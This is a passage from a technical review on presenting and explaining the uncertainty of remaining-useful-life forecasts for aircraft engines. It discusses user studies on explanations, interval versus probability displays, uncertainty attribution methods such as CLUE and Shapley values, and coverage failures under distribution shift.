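Explanations did help people detect deception in an earlier study by Lai and Tan, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, but that need not contradict these results. The model was right 87 per cent of the time, while people were right only 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Explanations made people accept the model's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. This raised accuracy because following that model was nearly always the better choice. The same explanations would have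 done harm with a poor model.

### Newer evidence on explanations

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8 per cent. After the explanation, their confidence had risen but their accuracy, at 48.8 per cent, had not. Judging from the reported statistics, the study had only about 27 participants.

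More strikingly, people made little use of the system. They had been told it was right about 76 per cent of the time, so accepting all its answers should have given them scores far above 50 per cent. People who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one, and each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37 per cent chance if they were one point more confident, and a 25 per cent chance if two points more confident.

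Experienced mechanics may be just as reluctant, and with better reason, since their confidence comes from years of practice. But confidence is a useful guide only if it matches accuracy. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants' confidence correlated with their accuracy (0.48). AI help made them slightly more confident, and adding explanations had no detectable further effect on confidence. Explanations may therefore not always inflate confidence, but neither experiment gives a planner reason to prefer them to a calibrated probability.

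These experiments differ from aircraft maintenance in two ways. The crowd workers learned within seconds whether they had been right, whereas a mechanic who removes an engine never finds out when it would have failed. The confidence scores also applied to a yes-or-no question, while a mechanic with an RUL forecast has the harder task of judging a range of flights against a maintenance date.

### Intervals, probabilities and full distributions

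The same forecast can lead to different decisions depending on how it is displayed. Suppose the predicted RUL is 40 flights with a standard deviation of 11, the next maintenance slot is 20 flights away, and the acceptable risk of failure before then is 5 per cent. The chance of failure before the slot is 3.5 per cent, so under this rule the engine can wait. But many planners shown the 95 per cent interval, which runs from 18 to 62 flights, would see that the slot falls inside it and replace the engine today.

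The mismatch arises because a 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent of the probability below its lower limit. A planner who schedules every slot before that interval applies a threshold of 2.5 per cent, probably without knowing it. For a threshold of 5 per cent, the display should use a 90 per cent interval, which here runs from 22 to 58 flights, so the slot falls before it. In general, the lower limit matches the threshold if the interval's level is one minus twice the threshold.

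| Acceptable risk before the slot | Matching interval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 99% |

A display can avoid this problem by giving the probability of failure before the slot. The planner can then compare 3.5 per cent with 5 per cent directly. Zhang and colleagues expressed confidence as a number of times out of ten because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Small risks need a larger base, because 3.5 per cent and 0.2 per cent both round to zero out of ten. With a base of 1,000, the display could show "About 35 in 1,000 engines like this one fail before the slot" for the first risk and "about 2 in 1,000" for the second.

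Maintenance usually involves more than one date, and a failure probability for one date is of little use if the date changes. Kamariotis and colleagues modelled a workshop that needed 20 flights' notice to obtain a part. One engine had 30 flights left when their rule triggered the order. Ten flights later, the rule triggered a replacement, although the part would not arrive for another ten flights. The resulting downtime cost as much as the replacement. A planner who had the risks for both dates could have ordered the part earlier or kept the engine flying until it arrived.

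The full distribution gives the risk of failure before any date, but the planner has to read it from a curve, as the area to the left of that date. People naturally look at the curve's highest point instead. The full distribution is most useful when it is lopsided. Lee and Mitici describe an engine with a mean predicted RUL of 16.9 flights and a true RUL of 14. A planner using the mean would have scheduled the replacement after 16 flights, which was too late. The distribution gave a more than 45 per cent chance that the engine would fail in fewer than 14 flights. Its peak was at 12 flights, but replacing the engine then would still have carried a large risk.

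For routine scheduling, the probability of failure before the next maintenance slot is probably the best main display, with the full distribution available when dates change. This recommendation follows from the arithmetic of the maintenance rule. Only an experiment with maintenance planners could show whether the display would improve their decisions.

### Ignoring a good model because its intervals are wide

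Even when uncertainty is displayed correctly, planners could come to override RUL forecasts that have wide intervals, as Bhatt and colleagues fear doctors would with a cancer model. In the study by Mitici and colleagues, the 95 per cent intervals were 44 to 48 flights wide on average. For an estimate of 40 flights, that is a range from about 17 to 63, which a planner might reasonably feel is too wide to be of much use.

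Yet a planner who ignored those forecasts would have had to schedule by age, at more than twice the cost and with about 62 failures in ten years. A wide interval justifies ignoring a forecast only if the alternative is more precise, and displays usually do not show the alternative's uncertainty. In the simulation by Kamariotis and colleagues, lifetimes had a standard deviation of 40 cycles, so a 95 per cent range for a new component was about 157 cycles wide. Seeing that range next to a forecast interval 46 flights wide would give a planner a fairer idea of what the network adds.

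Good decisions can also look like mistakes. In the first example, the planner replaced an engine because it had a 9 per cent chance of failing before the next slot. If the planner replaces 100 such engines, about 91 would have reached the slot safely. Mechanics will open engines that had about 40 flights left on average, and they may record each one as a false alert, which is already a problem for airlines.

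The mechanics would be wrong to conclude that the model had failed. A 9 per cent risk was too high to accept at these costs, but they could not learn that from any single engine.

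## What uncertainty estimates leave unexplained

A sound interval can help a planner decide when to send an engine to the workshop. It may be much less useful to the mechanics who then work on the engine, because engines with quite different problems can have the same interval.

### Two engines with the same forecast

Suppose a worn compressor raises an engine's exhaust temperature and lowers the pressure at the compressor outlet. Let T be the rise in temperature and P the fall in pressure, scaled so that both equal 1 when a worn compressor has 40 flights left. An airline uses an ensemble of three very simple models, which estimate RUL as

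- 110 − 38T − 32P,
- 110 − 35T − 35P,
- 110 − 32T − 38P.

Engine A has a worn compressor, with T = 1 and P = 1, and all three models estimate 40 flights. Engine B is healthy, but its temperature probe has drifted, so T = 2 and P = 0. The models estimate 34, 40 and 46 flights for it, with an average of 40 and a variance of 24. If the predicted noise variance is 44 for engine A and 20 for engine B, the total variance is 44 for both, and the planner sees 40 ± 13 flights for each engine.

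When two engines have the same predictive distribution, no rule that uses only that distribution can recommend different work for them, even if it is well calibrated. The distribution also doesn't show what evidence would change the estimate. Replacing the probe would raise engine B's estimate from 40 flights to 110 but leave engine A's at 40. A mechanic who knew this would probably replace engine B's probe first, because that is the cheaper job.

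Splitting the variance helps a little. More than half of engine B's variance is epistemic, compared with none of engine A's, which suggests that engine B's readings are unusual but does not point to the probe. Even this hint depends on which formulas the models happened to learn in training. If all three had learned the middle formula, they would agree on engine B as well, and its epistemic variance would be zero.

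The estimates can be well calibrated overall despite cases like engine B, because coverage can stay at 95 per cent if only a few engines in 100 have drifting probes.

### Confident for the wrong reason

Like the bearing networks, an RUL model can score well by using a false clue. For example, a workshop might fit a new type of probe, which reads slightly low, only to engines it already expects to remove early. The offset would then correlate with short life in the airline's records, and a network could learn to rely on it. Held-out engines from the same fleet would share the pattern, so both the predictions and the intervals would pass a calibration test. Once the workshop fitted the new probe to every engine, the network would predict short lives for healthy engines, with narrow intervals.

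In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for confident errors in a network that inspects photographs of electrical parts for surface defects. The network missed 19 of 110 defects, and flagging every verdict with a confidence below 95 per cent caught only two of them. The team then compared two heat maps, one showing the regions that support a given verdict and the other showing all the regions the network responds to. When these overlap in a certain way, the network has probably responded to a defect and still returned "no defect". This comparison caught ten of the 19 missed defects.

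The heat maps also raised 64 false alarms, against 13 for the confidence threshold. With either method, about one flag in seven marked a defect the network had missed, so a stricter confidence threshold might have caught more defects too. The study gives stronger evidence that networks make confident errors than that heat maps are the best way to find them. A more sensitive version of the heat-map method caught 17 of the 19 missed defects, but it also flagged 468 of the 894 sound parts.

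### Changing the readings until the model is certain

Some methods try to explain the uncertainty itself. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, proposed searching for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make a model more certain. The search minimises

L(z) = H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x₀),

where x₀ is the actual input and g is a generator, a network trained to turn a short code z into realistic inputs. H is the model's uncertainty about the generated input, and d is its distance from the actual one. A program starts from the code for the actual readings and adjusts it step by step to reduce L. Without the generator, the search tends to find noise-like changes that lower the model's uncertainty but would never occur in real data.

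For the three models above, the epistemic standard deviation is √6 × |T − P|, or 4.9 flights for engine B. The search can reduce this to zero by making T and P equal, and at least three changes of the same total size each do this.

| Changed readings | New estimate | What the change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0, P = 0 | 110 flights | The temperature probe reads too high |
| T = 1, P = 1 | 40 flights | Both sensors are wrong |
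| T = 2, P = 2 | Already failed | The pressure sensor has missed severe wear |

Any of these would show the mechanic that the temperature and pressure are inconsistent, which is more useful than an interval alone. But the method cannot determine which sensor is wrong, and therefore whether the engine is healthy or about to fail. The distance can include a penalty for changing the prediction, though Antorán and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their main experiments. A positive penalty would favour the middle row, for a reason unrelated to the engine. They recommend running the search from several starting points, which might find more than one of the three.

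Antorán and colleagues do not present these changes as causes. They also found that the result depends on the generator. If the generator is too simple to reproduce some detail of the input, it smooths that detail away, and the explanation includes this change even if the detail had no effect on the model's uncertainty.

In a user study of CLUE, machine-learning students saw one case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82 per cent of the time with CLUE's pairs, 62 per cent with pairs chosen by people or at random, and 53 per cent with a simple gradient method. CLUE helped people anticipate when a model would be uncertain, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions, and its data concerned law students and criminal defendants, not machines.

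### Attribution applied to the variance

The network calculates a predicted variance from its inputs, so attribution methods can assign it to sensors as they do a predicted RUL. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe a method by Iversen and colleagues that does this for a variance output. They also test a method for ensembles by Bley and colleagues, which explains each model's prediction separately, for example with Integrated Gradients, and measures how much each sensor's score varies between models.

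With a healthy engine as the baseline, the temperature scores for engine B are −76, −70 and −64, and the pressure scores are all zero. The method therefore attributes all of the epistemic variance of 24 to temperature, which gives the mechanic a good reason to check the probe. The check is necessary because the scores would be the same if a damaged turbine had really made the exhaust hotter.

Engine A is more awkward. Its temperature scores are −38, −35 and −32, and its pressure scores are −32, −35 and −38. Each set has a variance of 6, so the method attributes uncertainty to both sensors, although the three models agree exactly on 40 flights. The variance of a sum includes the covariance as well:

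Var(T score + P score) = 6 + 6 + 2 × (−6) = 0.

Schiller and colleagues use the method to report only the two variances, so it can overstate the prediction's uncertainty when sensors are linked.

Shapley values applied to the epistemic variance give a different answer. Adding temperature first raises the variance from 0 to 6, and adding it second lowers it from 6 to 0, so its average contribution is zero, as is that of pressure. Anyone using Shapley values must also choose which quantity to divide among the inputs. According to *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), researchers have divided residuals, likelihoods, interval widths and local variances, and each choice explains a different aspect of the uncertainty.

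Schiller and colleagues tested the ensemble method on wines described by 11 measurements and on handwritten digits. For the wines, they repeated each explanation with different random seeds and compared how the measurements ranked. The correlation between rankings was at least 0.96 for Integrated Gradients and two similar gradient-based methods, but at most 0.13 for sampled Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. They also moved one measurement at a time four standard deviations from its mean, which should make it a leading source of uncertainty. The altered measurement rose in the ranking with the gradient-based methods and fell with the sampled ones. In a similar test on the digits, the altered regions fell in the ranking with every method.

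Explanations of uncertainty have many of the weaknesses of ordinary attributions, and their faithfulness tests may be even harder to interpret. Replacing a reading that seems to cause uncertainty should make the model more certain, but it can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model less certain.

### Uncertainty about the explanation

The reverse approach is to estimate how uncertain an explanation is. Computing exact Shapley values for 18 sensor channels would require running a network on all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of channels. Cohen, Byon and Huan (2023), in *To Trust or Not*, therefore consider exact methods impractical for real-time prognostics. Programs instead sample random orders of the inputs and average the results, so the estimated values contain sampling error.

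Suppose a program samples 100 orders, which takes 1,900 runs of the network. The exhaust temperature changes the estimate by an average of −45 flights across these orders, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√100 = 2, so the 95 per cent interval for the score runs from about −49 to −41. Halving its width would take 400 orders. *To Trust or Not* calls this "explanation uncertainty" and estimates it for a problem from the PHM Society's 2021 data challenge. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* obtains similar intervals with Bayesian versions of two common methods and uses them to calculate how many samples are needed.

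Such intervals help rule out conclusions based on noise. If the scores for temperature and pressure are −45 ± 20 and −40 ± 20, a mechanic has no reason to prefer one to the other. But the intervals cover only sampling error, for one network and one baseline. Marx, Park and colleagues point out in *But Are You Sure?* that two models of nearly optimal accuracy can have vastly different explanations. More sampling cannot remove this difference, so they construct a set of explanations meant to cover the best possible model. Retraining similarly changed the explanations for the LSTMs tested on C-MAPSS.

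*UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty in Shapley values for tree models into aleatoric and epistemic parts. An engineer could take high epistemic uncertainty as a warning that more data might change the explanation, but low epistemic uncertainty would not show that the temperature probe was working.

### Models designed for both

Instead of explaining a black box afterwards, some researchers build models that are partly readable and also estimate uncertainty. Kraus and Feuerriegel (2019), in *Forecasting remaining useful life*, predict RUL as a sum of three terms:

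RUL = λ(t) + βᵀX + R.

Here λ(t) is the average remaining life of engines that have run for t flights, estimated from past lifetimes. The vector X holds the sensor readings, and β holds their coefficients. R is the output of a recurrent network that processes the engine's sensor history. An engineer can see how much each term adds to the forecast and, within βᵀX, how much each sensor adds.

This interpretability comes from the model's structure, although the title attributes it to "variational Bayesian inferences". Ordinary training could fit the same sum, and an engineer could read its terms just as well. Bayesian estimation adds a standard deviation for each coefficient. For example, the coefficient for the pressure at the high-pressure compressor outlet is 48.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That standard deviation may be too small, because the many readings behind it come from only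 100 training engines.

The model's average error was 13.3 flights, about two more than a recurrent network alone (11.2) and less than half that of a forecast from past lifetimes alone (27.4). But R remains a black box, although it accounts for only a small part of the variation. The most accurate version also replaces the readings in the linear term with up to 15 summary statistics per sensor, such as skewness, which makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Kraus and Feuerriegel compared the models by average error, which does not test whether the models' uncertainty estimates are right.

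For engine B, the linear term would show that a high temperature had shortened the forecast, and the mechanic could check the probe. The standard deviation of the temperature coefficient would not help, because it measures uncertainty about the effect of temperature, not the probe.

In *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework* (2025), Andringa, Baptista and Santos trained a Bayesian recurrent network on FD001 and searched for altered sensor readings that would raise or lower its prediction by ten flights. They also searched for alterations that would make the prediction more certain, much as CLUE does, but used these as extra training data instead of as explanations. The root-mean-square error fell from 9.56 to 8.47 flights.

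That gain may not come from the lower uncertainty. Adding counterfactuals with a shorter predicted life also reduced the error, to 9.01, but adding both shorter and longer ones raised it to 10.26. Andringa and colleagues recommend using a method designed to reduce uncertainty, such as CLUE, to do so more consistently.

They also suggest that counterfactuals could show how many flights a repair would add, which confuses the engine with the network's input, as *LioNets* did. They partly recognise this when they write that if poor lubrication has overheated an engine, the temperature is only a symptom and the mechanic should correct the lubrication.

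At the PHM Society's 2025 conference, Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao, in *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction*, presented a way to use the reliability records that airlines already keep. Their networks estimate a health index,

h(t) = 1 − btᵖ,

which starts at 1 and reaches zero at failure. The exponent p is common to the fleet, while b differs between engines. With p = 2 and b = 0.0001, an engine fails at 100 flights and has an index of 0.64 after 60. Past lifetimes determine which values of b are plausible. A distribution over b therefore gives a distribution over failure times, so the forecast and its uncertainty could both come from an equation that an engineer can read.

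In early tests on one N-CMAPSS set, a version with a fixed p had an average error of 6.5 flights, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary network. A version that learned the shape of the curve did better late in life, with an error of 5.3 flights after 45 cycles, but its error after five cycles was 41 flights. Goglio and colleagues had not yet added uncertainty estimates or separate indices for each type of fault. Until they do, engines A and B could have the same health index as well as the same RUL.

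### Dependence on a single input

Inspecting a model may also help engineers judge whether to trust its uncertainty estimates. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee used data from the months between for conformal calibration, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. For each task, Lee also calculated the top feature's share of total Shapley importance, using only data from before the test period.

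| What the model predicts | Share of the top feature | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54% | 77 points |
| Shipping conditions | 51% | 72 points |
| Shipping point | 49% | 19 points |
| Sales group | 47% | 71 points |
| Sales office | 43% | 0.1 points |
| Delivery terms, by item | 29% | 11 points |
| Plant | 24% | 11 points |
| Delivery terms, by sale | 24% | 9 points |

The rank correlation between the two columns of figures is 0.83. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. In at least two of the three worst cases, the top feature was a document number, and the training and test periods shared only about 2 per cent of these numbers. The models' prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed, indicating high confidence in wrong predictions.

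With only eight tasks, Lee could not separate the effect of concentration from that of the number of possible answers, because tasks with more possible answers also tended to lose more coverage. Adding eight tasks from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85 between concentration and coverage loss, which held up after allowing for the number of answers. But four of the added tasks involved no real shift, so they were unlikely to lose much coverage whatever their concentration. Lee's warning threshold of 40 per cent came from the original eight tasks, and two of the five tasks above it did not fail severely.

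The results also apply mainly to gradient boosting. For neural networks, the correlation was only 0.43 and could easily be due to chance. Lee suggests that networks more often fail because they are sensitive to many features at once. The study therefore gives engineers no threshold for RUL networks, but it shows that an attribution can contain a warning that measured coverage does not.

The principle applies to engine B. A model that estimated RUL as 110 − 70T would be as accurate as the ensemble while temperature and pressure moved together, but a drifting probe could make its estimate wrong by any amount without widening its interval. Engineers can test for this by adding artificial drift to one sensor at a time in data from engines with known failure times, then measuring the coverage again. With only 18 channels, they could test every sensor without an attribution. The workshop's practice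 of fitting new probes only to failing engines is harder to guard against, because nobody would think to simulate that pattern until they had seen that the network relied on it.
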